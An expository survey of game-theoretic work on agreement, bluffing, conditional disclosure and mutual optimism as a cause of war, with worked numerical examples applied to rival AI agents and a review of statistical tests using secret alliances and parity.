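Aaronson proves in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents with a common prior agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. He had expected to find that agreement could take absurdly long, which would have made Aumann's theorem of little use.

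In the bargaining model, two agents can still make a deal if their estimates of agent 1's chance of winning differ by no more than the total cost of fighting, so ε is that cost, which is 0.30 in the example. For a 90% probability of getting that close, δ is 0.1 and the limit is 1/(0.1 × 0.09), or about 111 messages. If each agent's cost of fighting is only 0.02, ε falls to 0.04 and the limit rises to 6,250 messages. Two programs could exchange that many, though diplomats hardly could. These are upper limits, and two messages were enough for the strong agents above.

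The proof tracks the average square of the forecasts. When an agent hears a forecast and revises its own, the average square of its new forecast exceeds that of the forecast it heard by the average squared difference between the two. Agent 1's forecasts of 0.70 and 0.30 have an average square of 0.29. After hearing them, agent 2 puts agent 1's chance at 0.50, 0.90, 0.10 or 0.50, depending on the pairing, and these have an average square of 0.33. The increase is 0.04 because agent 2's new forecast differs from agent 1's by 0.20 in every pairing, and the square of 0.20 is 0.04. Each disagreement raises the average square, which cannot exceed 1, so large disagreements can recur only a limited number of times.

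Aaronson also points out that an agent that announces its estimate should expect the other's revised estimate to match it on average, which people in most arguments do not expect. In the example, agent 1 announces 0.70, and agent 2's revised estimate of agent 1's chance will be 0.50 if agent 2 is strong and 0.90 if it is weak, so agent 1 should expect an average of 0.70. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to stay well below 0.70 whatever agent 1 announces, it must think that one of the theorem's conditions has failed, for instance because agent 2 does not believe agent 1.

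### Why a weak agent would claim to be strong

All of these results assume honest reports, but the agents in the example have good reason to lie. Suppose they believed each other's announcements and divided the prize according to their revised chances of winning. An honest weak agent would get 0.10 of the prize against a strong opponent and 0.50 against a weak one, for an average of 0.30. If it announced 0.70 instead, it would get 0.50 and 0.90, for an average of 0.70. Every weak agent would therefore claim to be strong, the announcements would carry no information, and two strong agents would each still forecast a 0.70 chance of winning.

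No arrangement for dividing the prize can prevent every war between these agents if it relies on claims that nobody can check. Suppose one did. If claiming to be strong brought a larger average share than claiming to be weak, weak agents would claim to be strong too, so both types of agent 1 must receive the same average share, and so must both types of agent 2. The two averages add up to 1. But a strong agent expects 0.55 from fighting an unknown opponent, so the averages would have to add up to at least 1.10 for the strong types of both agents to accept peace.

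Reputation helps somewhat if the agents meet often. An agent that announced 0.70 whether it was strong or weak would win only half of the contests it fought, and opponents who tracked its record would stop believing it. But a bluff that leads to a settlement produces no contest, and so no evidence against the bluffer, which means that opponents take longer to detect an agent's bluffing the more often it succeeds.

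Lehrer and Samet show that, for some questions, two agents cannot agree on a probability while revealing little of what they know. If each agent's strength is a whole number known only to itself, it cannot be common knowledge between them that both see, say, a 60% chance that agent 2 is stronger. When only finitely many numbers remain possible, this is because an agent with the highest of them would know that its opponent was not stronger and would not answer 60%. If the agents honestly discussed which of them was stronger, their estimates could therefore settle only when both knew the answer, which gives an agent with something to hide a reason not to start.

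### Different priors and limited reasoning

Even honest agents may fail to agree if they lack a common prior. Suppose both agents know that both are strong, but training has led each to believe that its own style of attack wins 70% of contests between strong agents. They have no private information left to share, yet their estimates of their own chances still add up to 1.40, and the bargaining range is still empty. Separately trained models could easily differ in this way, though training on similar material would bring their priors closer.

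Aumann saw that his theorem might count against the assumption of common priors, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree about probabilities. He did not think this was conclusive, since people may also suspect each other of systematic biases. Aaronson gives an argument, which he credits to Cowen and Hanson, for treating different priors as a puzzle. Whatever made two people's priors differ, they had the same prior before it happened. Someone who learned that other genes would have given them the opposite opinion might wonder why they should trust their own.

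This argument may have more force for AI agents than for people, because developers keep records of how they trained a model. If two agents' priors differ because one trained on more battle simulations, the difference reflects evidence they can share. If the priors differ only because training began from different random numbers, neither agent has a good reason to prefer its own. Trained models may not treat these differences as they should, however.

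Agents with limited computing power face a separate difficulty. If the state of the world takes 10,000 bits to describe, a perfect reasoner needs a probability for each of 2^10,000 possible states. Aaronson designed a procedure that would let limited agents imitate perfect reasoners so well that no observer could tell the difference. Its running time does not grow with the number of bits, but grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With the values used above, ε = 0.30 and δ = 0.1, this quantity is more than a million before any constants, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure is impractical. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that if agents announce the action they think best instead of a probability, they may exchange arbitrarily many bits before they agree, even in games that require little communication.

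*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) takes a more practical approach that assumes neither perfect reasoning nor common priors. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model have different information about each patient and take turns revising their forecasts. The only requirement is conversation calibration. Across the cases in which the model gives a particular forecast in reply to a particular forecast from the doctor, the outcomes must match the model's forecast on average, and the same must hold for the doctor. A strong agent that kept forecasting 0.70 after hearing an opponent announce 0.70 would fail, and one that moved to 0.50 would pass. Over a long enough series of cases, the two agree within 1/(δε²) rounds in all but a fraction δ of them, the same limit as Aaronson's.

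Collina and colleagues also show how to convert any predictive model into one that meets the requirement, which makes this the most usable of the agreement results for AI agents. But the model has to see the outcomes of many cases to learn to meet it. Agents that bid against each other thousands of times a day might have such a history, at least for contests they did not settle, but agents advising two governments in their first crisis would not. The doctor and the model also share the goal of finding the right answer, whereas a weak agent in a dispute benefits if its opponent gets the answer wrong.

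### Proving strength

An agent whose opponent doesn't believe its claim might be able to prove it. AI agents could have unusual ways to do this, such as letting the opponent inspect their code. Economists have found that the ability to prove private information can lead everyone to reveal it, a result they call unraveling. In the example, a strong agent would prove its strength because its opponent would otherwise assume it was weak. The opponent would therefore infer that an agent offering no proof was weak, and both agents would know both types before they bargained.

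Unraveling depends on weakness being the only reason to stay silent. Suppose half of all strong agents have no way to prove their strength. Of the agents that stay silent, two thirds are weak and one third are strong, so a strong agent facing a silent opponent estimates its chance of winning at 2/3 × 0.90 + 1/3 × 0.50, or about 0.77. When two strong agents both lack proof, their estimates add up to 1.53, a larger joint overestimate than if no agent could prove its strength. Such pairs meet in one contest in sixteen, compared with one in four when no agent has proof. In this example, letting only some strong agents prove their strength would therefore make war less frequent but the remaining disagreements larger.

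An agent may also refuse to prove its strength because the proof would reveal other information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt a model of war from Slantchev and Tarar in which one country's army has a weak point. If that country lets inspectors assess its strength, the inspectors will also find the weak point, which the opponent can then exploit in a sneak attack.

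The example shows how this blocks disclosure. Suppose everyone knows that agent 1 is strong, agent 2 is strong or weak with equal probability, and agent 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A strong agent 2 expects 0.35 from war and a weak one expects −0.05. If agent 1 offers 0.35, both types accept and it keeps 0.65. If it offers nothing, a weak agent 2 gives in and a strong one fights, so agent 1 gets an average of 1/2 × 1.00 + 1/2 × 0.35 = 0.675. Agent 1 therefore offers nothing and risks a war. The missing information can cause war here even though this is not mutual optimism in the strict sense, since the two strong agents' demands of 0.55 and 0.35 leave room for a deal.

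If a strong agent 2 proved its strength, agent 1 would offer it 0.35, exactly what agent 2 expects from war. Avoiding war would spare both sides the losses from fighting, but agent 1 would keep the entire gain. If the proof also exposed a weak point, and the resulting attack took 0.10 from agent 2, it would end up with 0.25, so it does better to say nothing and fight. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a wider class of situations in which one party learns what the other knows and then sets terms that leave the other no better off than if it had refused them. In some equilibria, the party with the evidence does worse than if it had none to show.

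### Disclosure with conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to let an agent disclose its type only to an opponent that has committed in advance to how it will respond. In the example, agent 2 would prove its type only if agent 1 had committed to leave the weak point alone and to give agent 2 a share equal to its true chance of winning. A strong agent 2 then receives 0.50 instead of 0.35, and a weak one receives 0.10 instead of nothing. Agent 1 keeps 0.50 or 0.90, for an average of 0.70, which is more than the 0.675 it expected from its gamble. A weak agent 2 can't claim the strong agent's share because it can't prove that it is strong.

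They prove more generally that, with such conditional commitments, agents can reach any feasible outcome that gives every type of agent at least what it could secure if the others punished it while keeping their own information secret. This includes every such outcome that wastes nothing. The earlier argument about average shares no longer applies, because it relied on weak agents being able to pass for strong ones.

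The scheme seems circular because each agent's decision to disclose depends on the other's. If two programs each decided by simulating the other, they would never stop. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with a program that, with a small probability, discloses and cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it cooperates only if the opponent discloses and cooperates in its simulation. An opponent can exploit the unconditional cooperation only slightly. If that probability is 1% and no payoff exceeds 1, the opponent gains at most about 0.02 by cheating.

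Simple disclosure would be enough if agents could prove their strength without revealing anything else. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the work, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) doubt that AI agents will always be able to do this. If an agent has to prove its strength by sharing all the parameters of a neural network that has no cleanly separated parts, its opponent may also find weaknesses to exploit.

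The conditional scheme has a similar problem, because an agent that shares its source code to show its commitments may also reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from the code for its secrets. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything more, the box would delete its contents. The agents would still have to prove that the code they showed actually governed their behaviour.

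DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency their scheme requires. They also doubted that independently trained agents could read each other's commitments, which may be implicit in the parameters of a neural network, unless their developers coordinated. Rival states or companies, whose agents would need the scheme most, have the least reason to coordinate. The developers would also have to agree on a division in advance. Two strong agents can settle on any split from 0.35 to 0.65, and if their developers built them to insist on different splits in that range, each might conclude that the other is cheating and fight.

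## Can rational opponents fight because both are optimistic?

Each strong agent in the example gives itself a 70% chance of winning because it knows its own strength and thinks its opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak. An opponent's willingness to fight is evidence that it is strong, since a weak agent would have less reason to fight. Game theorists disagree about whether two rational sides that take this evidence into account could still go to war because both are optimistic.

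### Why rational traders refuse to bet

Economists studied the problem first. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem. Suppose two traders have a common prior and want to trade a share only because each has private information about its future value. If the buyer thinks the price will rise and the seller thinks it will fall, both expect to profit, but each should wonder what the other knows. Milgrom and Stokey showed that it cannot be common knowledge between rational traders that both expect to profit from such a trade.

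The political scientists Fey and Ramsay applied this reasoning to war in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) and introduced it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins one unit from the other, and each pays a fee of less than 1/6 of a unit.

A player who considers only her own die would play with a 4, a 5 or a 6. With a 4, Alice beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two, so she expects to gain 1/6 before the fee. But if Bob reasons the same way, he plays only with a 4 or more, and Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6, and so should Bob. A 5 can't beat either of those numbers, so both should play only with a 6. But two players with 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so rational players never play.

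### Fey and Ramsay's theorem

Fey and Ramsay proved a similar result for war. They assumed that the two sides have a common prior, that war destroys something of value, and that war breaks out only if both sides choose to fight. They also assumed that either side can always get a negotiated settlement instead, on terms that may depend on the two sides' strength but not on how they behave in the crisis. Under these assumptions, war never occurs in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

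They wanted a setting in which either side could have the settlement if it preferred it to war, so that war would require optimism on both sides. If war did not occur even there, they argued, mutual optimism could not explain it. They did not claim that every crisis meets these conditions.

Suppose the settlement in the strong-and-weak example is an even split, worth 0.50 to each agent. On its private information, a strong agent values war at 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, so fighting looks better. A weak agent can expect at most 0.35 from war, even against another weak agent, so it always settles. A strong agent that chooses to fight therefore still gets the settlement if its opponent is weak, and goes to war only if its opponent is also strong. That war is worth 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35, less than the settlement. If there is any chance that a strong opponent will fight, a strong agent does better to settle,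 and all four pairings end in peace.

The forecast of 0.70 was accurate on average across all opponents, but the agent would have fought only the stronger half of them. Auction theorists call this problem the winner's curse. A winning bidder learns that everyone else valued the object less, and should have allowed for that in the bid.

Adding more types of agent would make no difference. A side chooses to fight only if it expects at least as much from the wars it would actually get into as from settling. The two sides' payoffs add up to 1 if they settle, but if they fight, the costs of war reduce the total to 0.70 in this example, so war can't give both sides at least as much on average as settling.

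The theorem also holds for some agents that reason badly, such as those that overlook part of their information. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) gives the example of a ruler who recognizes an imminent victory but never a certain defeat. An agent that failed to notice its own weakness would think itself equally likely to be strong or weak. It would give itself a 50% chance of winning, value war at 0.35 and still settle.

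Fey and Ramsay extend the result to some differences in priors, but it cannot hold for all of them. The two strong agents that each trusted their own style of attack would still value war at 0.55 after inferring that the opponent was strong, so both would fight. For separately trained AI agents, such a difference in priors may be the most realistic reason the theorem would not apply.

### The power to impose peace

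Slantchev and Tarar accept Fey and Ramsay's proof but reject its assumptions about bargaining. Suppose two strong agents know each other's strength, so each values war at 0.35, and the settlement gives 0.80 to agent 1 and 0.20 to agent 2. Agent 2 would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules it must accept the settlement if agent 1 chooses it. Peace then prevails even though neither agent lacks information and one prefers war. Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"*, remark that under such rules the United States could have won the second phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents.

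Both strong agents prefer the even split above to fighting each other, so this objection doesn't apply directly to it. A second objection, in the appendix, does. Under that split, a strong agent gets 0.50 from a weak opponent whether or not it stands firm, so it has no possible gain to weigh against the risk of meeting a strong opponent. Its beliefs about how likely that is therefore make no difference.

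Slantchev and Tarar therefore add a small reward for standing firm. Suppose both agents know that agent 1 is weak. If agent 1 stands firm and agent 2 gives way, agent 1 gets 0.55 instead of 0.50. A weak agent 2 gives way, because the remaining 0.45 is more than the 0.35 it expects from war. A strong agent 2 fights, which leaves agent 1 with −0.05. By standing firm, agent 1 therefore gains 0.05 if agent 2 is weak and loses 0.55 if agent 2 is strong. The risk is worth taking if the chance of a strong opponent is below one in twelve, and war then breaks out whenever agent 2 is strong.

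They correctly point out that even a tiny reward for toughness makes war possible again, but a reward of 0.01 would tempt agent 1 only if the chance of a strong opponent were below one in 56. Small rewards therefore produce only small risks of war, and the theorem remains a fair approximation when behaviour hardly affects the terms.

Slantchev and Tarar also argue that a crisis differs too much from a trade for the no-trade logic to apply. A dissatisfied state can threaten to attack, whereas a trader who wants a deal cannot force the other side to accept it or to pay compensation for refusing. A weak state may also act eager to fight in the hope of better terms, while a trader with bad news has no reason to act eager to trade, since the other side might accept. Eagerness is therefore much weaker evidence of strength in a crisis than in the dice game.

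### One final offer

In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, the two sides bargain over the terms of peace. One makes a single offer, and the other accepts it or fights. The earlier example follows these rules, with a strong agent 1 facing an agent 2 that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Agent 1 could secure peace by offering 0.35, but it does slightly better on average by offering nothing, which only a weak agent 2 accepts. War therefore breaks out half the time, although neither agent has made a mistake.

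Agent 1 takes the gamble only if it is optimistic enough that agent 2 is weak. With these numbers, it does so when it believes the chance that agent 2 is strong is below about 54%.

| Chance that agent 2 is strong | Agent 1's best offer | Risk of war | Agent 1's value of war | Sum with a strong agent 2's value of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | none | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.35 | none | 0.51 | 0.86 |
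| 50% | nothing | 50% | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 30% | nothing | 30% | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 10% | nothing | 10% | 0.71 | 1.06 |

Slantchev and Tarar call agent 1 optimistic if it thinks the chance that agent 2 is strong is small enough to justify making the low offer. They call agent 2 optimistic if it is strong. By this definition, war occurs in their model if and only if both agents are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, object that this is true by definition, because the threshold for optimism is the threshold for risking war. They add that agent 2 can't be optimistic about the odds because it knows the true ones. For bargaining models they use the strict definition of mutual optimism, which requires the two agents' values for war to add up to more than 1. When agent 2 is equally likely to be strong or weak, agent 1's value and a strong agent 2's value add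 up to 0.90. Both would rather accept any deal that gave agent 1 between 0.55 and 0.65 than fight, but they fight because agent 1 demands more. The sum exceeds 1 only when the chance that agent 2 is strong is below 25%.

The table also illustrates a puzzle that *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2016) points out. Once agent 1 is optimistic enough to gamble, more optimism makes war less likely, which is odd if optimism causes war. This happens because agent 1's optimism is well founded in this model. If it thinks only 10% of opponents are strong, then only 10% are, and the gamble seldom ends in war.

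Unfounded optimism, by contrast, can cause wars that a calibrated agent would avoid. Suppose 80% of opponents are strong. A calibrated agent 1 would offer 0.35 and avoid every war. An overconfident agent 1 that believed only 10% were strong would offer nothing and fight 80% of the time. Overconfidence accounts for all of the wars in this case, although rational agents can fight in other cases without any error.

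Fey and Ramsay also show that if agent 2 has even slight doubts about agent 1's strength, a weak agent 2 must sometimes refuse the offer, so the claim that war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic no longer holds. They grant that these refusals become vanishingly rare as the doubt shrinks. Slight doubt therefore hardly changes how often the gamble ends in war.

### Whether one more call would prevent the war

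Fey and Ramsay have another objection to the final offer. When agent 2 refuses, agent 1 learns that agent 2 is strong and would now offer 0.35, but the rules forbid a second offer. Fey and Ramsay argue that if the two sides had a hotline, one would always call with a proposal that the other would accept.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that a refusal need not end the proposer's optimism. Suppose the opponent's chance of winning is 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on whether it is weak, middling or very strong, and that war costs each side 0.10. The proposer thinks the opponent has a 37% chance of being weak, 33% of being middling and 30% of being very strong. Its best offer is 0.15, which only a weak opponent accepts. After a refusal, the proposer puts the chance that the opponent is very strong at 48%. If it could make one last offer, it would still propose only 0.40, and a very strong opponent would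 refuse again and fight.

They also argue that a hotline that always worked would defeat its own purpose. Suppose agent 1 is content with the status quo and can prevent war at any moment by calling again. It has no reason to concede anything and can keep making unacceptable offers as long as agent 2 keeps refusing them. Agent 2 can win concessions only if its refusal might really lead to war. If the hotline worked only a limited number of times, the last call would become the final offer. Two programs could exchange thousands of offers before a deadline, which might remove much of the uncertainty, but one offer would still be the last.

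Slantchev and Tarar describe other ways optimism could lead rational sides into war. A strong side whose opponent underrates it may take steps that risk war to show its strength, because a weak side would not dare to copy them. An optimistic government may also arm too little to make a strong opponent back down. They concede that when neither side has all the bargaining power, some equilibria do not involve gambling on a low offer.

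### When either side can start a war

Fey and Ramsay also studied crises in which either side can start a war alone. In the strong-and-weak example, with the even split still the only available settlement, an agent's choice now matters only when its opponent would not attack. If strong agents attack and weak ones don't, each agent's choice matters only against weak opponents. War against a weak opponent is worth 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 to a strong agent, which is more than the even split, so strong agents attack. It is worth only 0.35 to a weak agent, which is less than the even split, so weak agents don't. War breaks out in three of the four pairings, compared with none when both sides had to agree to it.

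In two of these three pairings, only one agent is optimistic. More generally, Fey and Ramsay prove that whenever either side can start a war and war occurs in equilibrium, it also occurs in some case without mutual optimism. They compare this to offices that two graduate students share, where either student can switch on the light. Some offices are lit with only one student inside, so finding both students in a lit office doesn't show that it took both to light it.

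They also show that mutual optimism isn't always enough for war. Suppose a third of countries can attack with a new weapon such as poison gas, a third can only defend against it, and a third can do neither. Attackers beat unprotected countries 90% of the time and lose to defenders 70% of the time, while every other pairing is even. If war costs each side 0.05, attackers and defenders each expect about 0.52 from war given their private information, slightly more than the 0.5 from an even split. But attackers start wars anyway, so a defender's decision matters only against countries that are not attackers. Its defence gives it no advantage over those countries, so fighting them is worth only 0.45. Two defenders therefore settle although both are optimistic.

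Fey and Ramsay note that war can occur even when no country is optimistic. Suppose a third of countries have a hidden vulnerability, and the others beat them 65% of the time. All other contests are even, and war costs each side 0.10. A sound country values war with an unknown opponent at 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, less than the 0.50 it would get from an even split, and a vulnerable country values it still less. But if each sound country expects the other sound countries to attack anyway, its own decision matters only against vulnerable opponents, where war is worth 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55. All sound countries then attack, and war breaks out in eight cases out of nine.

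This last war happens less because strength is hidden than because each side expects to be attacked. The example also has a peaceful equilibrium, in which sound countries average 0.50 instead of 0.45 and vulnerable ones gain even more. Two agents that could talk beforehand would have good reason to choose peace, since neither type would gain by misleading its opponent into war.

All these examples also fix the settlement at an even split. When a strong agent attacks a weak one in the four pairings, the weak agent would have conceded more than half, but it can't under the rules. Slantchev and Tarar agree that when a war breaks out because one side isn't allowed to make concessions, mutual optimism is not the cause. A fairer test of their position would let the sides bargain while each is uncertain of the other's strength.

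Fey and Ramsay also examined this case. Suppose war costs the strong and weak agents from the earlier example 0.05 each, and agent 1 makes a final offer without knowing agent 2's type. A strong agent 2 expects at least 0.45 from war, so agent 1 can keep at most 0.55 in any deal with it. A strong agent 1 expects 0.65 from fighting an unknown opponent, so it won't offer a deal that a strong agent 2 would accept.

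If a weak agent 1 reveals its weakness through its offer, a strong agent 2 will insist on at least 0.85, leaving agent 1 at most 0.15. Agent 1 does better by demanding just under 0.55, which a weak agent 2 accepts and a strong one refuses. This gives agent 1 about 0.30 on average. A strong agent 2 therefore fights whether agent 1 is weak or strong. When agent 1 is weak, the two agents value war at 0.65 and 0.25, which add up to only 0.90, so war does not require mutual optimism in the strict sense, even with free bargaining and doubt on both sides.

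In 2016 Fey and Ramsay tried several other definitions of mutual optimism, such as both sides being strong or their estimates of their own chances of winning adding up to more than 1. None of these definitions made mutual optimism both necessary and sufficient for war. They found that stronger agents run greater risks than weaker ones, partly because a proposer shows its strength by making a tough demand. This holds even when nearly everyone is pessimistic.

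A cause can fail this test and still be important. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it greatly raises the risk. Mutual optimism might raise the risk of war in the same way, although Fey and Ramsay's examples show that more optimism does not always mean more war. We would need evidence from real crises to learn how often optimism raises the risk.

### Willingness to fight as evidence of strength

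In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, Debs questions whether a side's eagerness to fight reveals its strength. The side may be eager because it has good news about its strength, or because its resolve is high and it would fight even with poor odds. An opponent that sees only the eagerness can't tell which, so it has less reason to lower its estimate of its own chances.

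Suppose two strong agents each see the other mobilize. If only strong agents ever mobilize, each lowers its estimated chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.50. But some weak agents may mobilize too, because they would rather fight with poor odds than give way completely. If half of weak agents would do so, one mobilized opponent in three is weak, and a strong agent puts its chance of winning at about 0.63. With costs of 0.15, two strong agents can still find a deal. If 80% of weak agents would mobilize, the estimate falls only to about 0.68. Each strong agent then values war at about 0.53 after costs, and no deal can satisfy both. They remain mutually optimistic in the strict sense even after each has seen that the other is ready to fight.

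Debs thinks this happened in 1914. When Russia ordered general mobilization, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. In his account, Russian officials arguably lacked confidence in victory but preferred war because of their high resolve. German and French leaders welcomed their enemies' choice of war because it seemed to justify their own offensive plans. He adds that leaders have political reasons to say they are fighting because their prospects are good, since this preserves their honour and motivates their troops, so their opponents rightly discount what they say in public.

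Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem still holds when resolve is private. They allowed each side to have private information about its costs, and the two sides' payoffs from war still sum to less than 1 whenever war destroys something. Unless a side values the fighting itself, Debs's mechanism therefore needs another departure from their assumptions, such as letting either side start the war. Under such rules, it explains how two sides could stay optimistic about their strength after watching each other prepare to fight, which Slantchev and Tarar left unexplained.

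The Russian case, however, suggests optimism on one side and resolve on the other, though it could still meet the strict definition. Suppose Russian leaders gave themselves a 40% chance of winning and thought their losses from war would be tiny compared with what was at stake. They would then have valued war at about 0.40. If German leaders valued it at 0.65, no deal would have satisfied both sides. Historians have no such figures, and some evidence suggests that leaders expected a ruinous war.

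### What the dispute is about

The two camps largely agree about the logic. Slantchev and Tarar call Fey and Ramsay's mathematics "impeccable", and Fey and Ramsay accept that a final offer can lead rational sides into war. They disagree about how to define optimism, and so about whether a strong agent 2 that refuses a low offer is optimistic or merely well informed. The probability of war in the example is 50% under either definition. The distinction does matter to anyone who wants to prevent such wars, because agent 1 is the one that lacks information, and showing agent 2 better evidence would achieve nothing.

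Their disagreement about the rules of bargaining has larger consequences. With the same agents, beliefs and even split, war never occurs if both sides must agree to it, but occurs in three pairings out of four if either side can start it. Most crises between states seem closer to the second rule. Which rule applies to AI agents would depend on the setting. Two trading programs cannot force each other to trade, so the no-trade logic applies to them fairly directly. But when agents act for two rival companies, either one might be able to start a patent suit or a price war.

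The builders of a platform for AI agents could sometimes choose the rule. If they required both agents to confirm any contest and otherwise split the prize evenly, they would prevent every war in the example. But a strong agent facing a weak opponent would then get 0.50 instead of the 0.75 it would get from fighting, so its owner would have a reason to take it off the platform.

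## Secret alliances and other statistical tests

Researchers rarely know what both sides of a crisis believed, especially when it ended peacefully. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, points out that historians still disagree even about what German leaders believed in 1914, and that archives usually hold less about crises that did not end in war.

We can't use public measures of strength to test whether mutual optimism causes war, because they leave out the private information that lets rational sides disagree. If a state doubles its tank force in full view of its rival, its estimate of its own chance of winning rises, the rival's estimate of its own chance falls by about as much, and the sum of the two hardly changes. A test needs a source of strength that was hidden at the time and has since become known.

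### Alliances the opponent did not know about

The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances to test whether mutual optimism leads to war in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). A government with a secret ally knows what help to expect, but its opponent doesn't know about the ally and prepares to face a weaker coalition. The Chicago Policy Review summarizes the article in *When the Unknown Creates False Optimism*.

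Bas and Schub estimated how each state in a pair would have judged its own chance of winning against the other. They took each state's strength from the Composite Index of National Capabilities, which combines figures on population, industry and armed forces, and used a second data set to identify alliance treaties with secret terms. They added the strength of each state's public and secret allies to its own, leaving out any ally it shared with the opponent. They then compared this total with the strength of the opponent's coalition that the state could see, plus a guess at the help the opponent would get from secret allies.

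In a simplified example of the measure, two states have 10 units of strength each, and a state's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. Each state adds 5 units to its estimate of the other's strength to allow for secret help. If neither has a secret ally, each estimates its chance of winning at 10/25, or 0.40, and the estimates add up to 0.80. If the first state has a secret ally with 30 units, its estimate is 40/55, or about 0.73. The second state's estimate is still 0.40, so the sum rises to about 1.13.

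The outcome was whether a militarized dispute began, meaning that one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. With other factors held constant, mutual optimism raised the probability of a dispute from 2.7% to 4.3%. That relative increase is large, about 60%, but more than 95% of the optimistic pairs still had no dispute. When Bas and Schub instead used the sum of the two estimates, an increase from 0.8 to 1.3 raised the probability only from 2.6% to 3.1%.

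One reason for such a small effect is that, in the bargaining model, a sum of 1.13 still leaves room for a deal when the combined cost of fighting is 0.30, and even a sum of 1.30 only just eliminates it. The dispute data also fit the theory imperfectly, since most militarized disputes never become wars, and a government may make a threat because it expects the other side to settle.

Bas and Schub ran several versions of the model and controlled for the two states' relative power, distance from each other, types of government and existing alliances. Their data omit undiscovered secret alliances and public alliances with secret clauses, so they probably counted some pairs of states as fully informed that were not. They may therefore have understated the effect.

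A bias in the other direction is more worrying. Lindsey objects that states with secret alliances probably already differ from other states, since a government that intends to fight has good reason to look for allies secretly. Suppose pairs that include such a government have a 20% chance of a dispute and all other pairs have a 2% chance. If one in eight of the pairs with a secret alliance includes a government that plans to fight, compared with one in 25 of the rest, the dispute rates are about 4.3% and 2.7%. These rates match Bas and Schub's figures even though the alliances have no effect in this example, and none of their controls measures an intention to fight.

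A useful test would compare alliances that stayed secret with similar ones that leaked before a crisis. A leak corrects the opponent's false impression without changing the government's hostile plans. If the leaked alliances preceded just as many disputes, optimism would be a poor explanation.

Lindsey raises the same objection to a 2004 study by Brian Lai, which found that crises more often ended in war when states mobilized in secret. He adds that neither study can distinguish rational from irrational optimism. A state with a secret ally might judge the balance correctly while its opponent does not, or it might overrate its ally.

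Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia protested, counting on Russian support. In their account, Austria-Hungary and Serbia expected very different things of Germany, which made the crisis worse. Germany then openly backed Austria-Hungary, Russia gave way, and Serbia had to accept the annexation. The case fits the idea that better information can restore a deal, but it isn't an example of optimism causing war, because no war followed.

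### Evenly matched opponents

Other researchers have used uncertainty as a stand-in for optimism, and an even balance of power as a stand-in for uncertainty. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, used a model in which one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing what the other would accept. He argued that states with nearly equal power have the most private information relative to each other, and found that such states are more likely to enter militarized disputes.

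Secret strength matters more when the sides are evenly matched. If two states appear to have 10 units each, but one secretly has a fifth more, its true chance of winning is 0.545 instead of the 0.50 that its opponent assumes. If the stronger state appears to have 40 units against 10, secretly having a fifth more raises its chance only from 0.80 to 0.83. Both differences are far smaller than a combined cost of 0.30, so hidden strength would have to be much larger to produce mutual optimism at parity.

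Governments can also be uncertain without being optimistic. If two governments each give themselves a 50% chance of winning a war, they are as uncertain as possible about who would win, but their estimates add up to 1. Parity may matter for other reasons too, for instance because states of roughly equal strength are often rivals, or because one is overtaking the other and creating a commitment problem.

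Uncertainty seems to have the opposite effect when it is measured differently. According to the Chicago Policy Review, scholars had agreed until recently that evenly matched pairs of states were more inclined to fight. But in another study, from 2014, Bas and Schub measured uncertainty from the balance of power across the whole international system and found that greater uncertainty made conflict less likely. A government that is unsure who will join a war may be more careful about starting one.

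Intelligence reports let researchers check the proxy against what officials wrote at the time. In *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, Irajpanah (2023) used software to analyse the language of 188 National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments that American intelligence agencies prepare for policymakers. The analysts expressed at least as much uncertainty about evenly matched adversaries as about unequal ones. This mildly supports Reed's proxy, but Irajpanah interprets informational theories as predicting more uncertainty when adversaries are unequal. If researchers disagree about what the theory predicts, a correlation between parity and conflict is weak evidence for it. The estimates also cover only the American side, and measuring a joint overestimate requires records from both sides.

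### Whether fighting ends the disagreement

If disagreement about strength starts wars, fighting should help to end them, because governments can't bluff as easily in battle as in negotiations. Game theorists such as Slantchev expect the two sides' beliefs to converge as they fight. In a 2004 study, he found that wars between evenly matched states last longer, which fits this theory if such states have more to learn about their relative strength. But evenly matched armies may also take longer to defeat each other even if both know the balance exactly.

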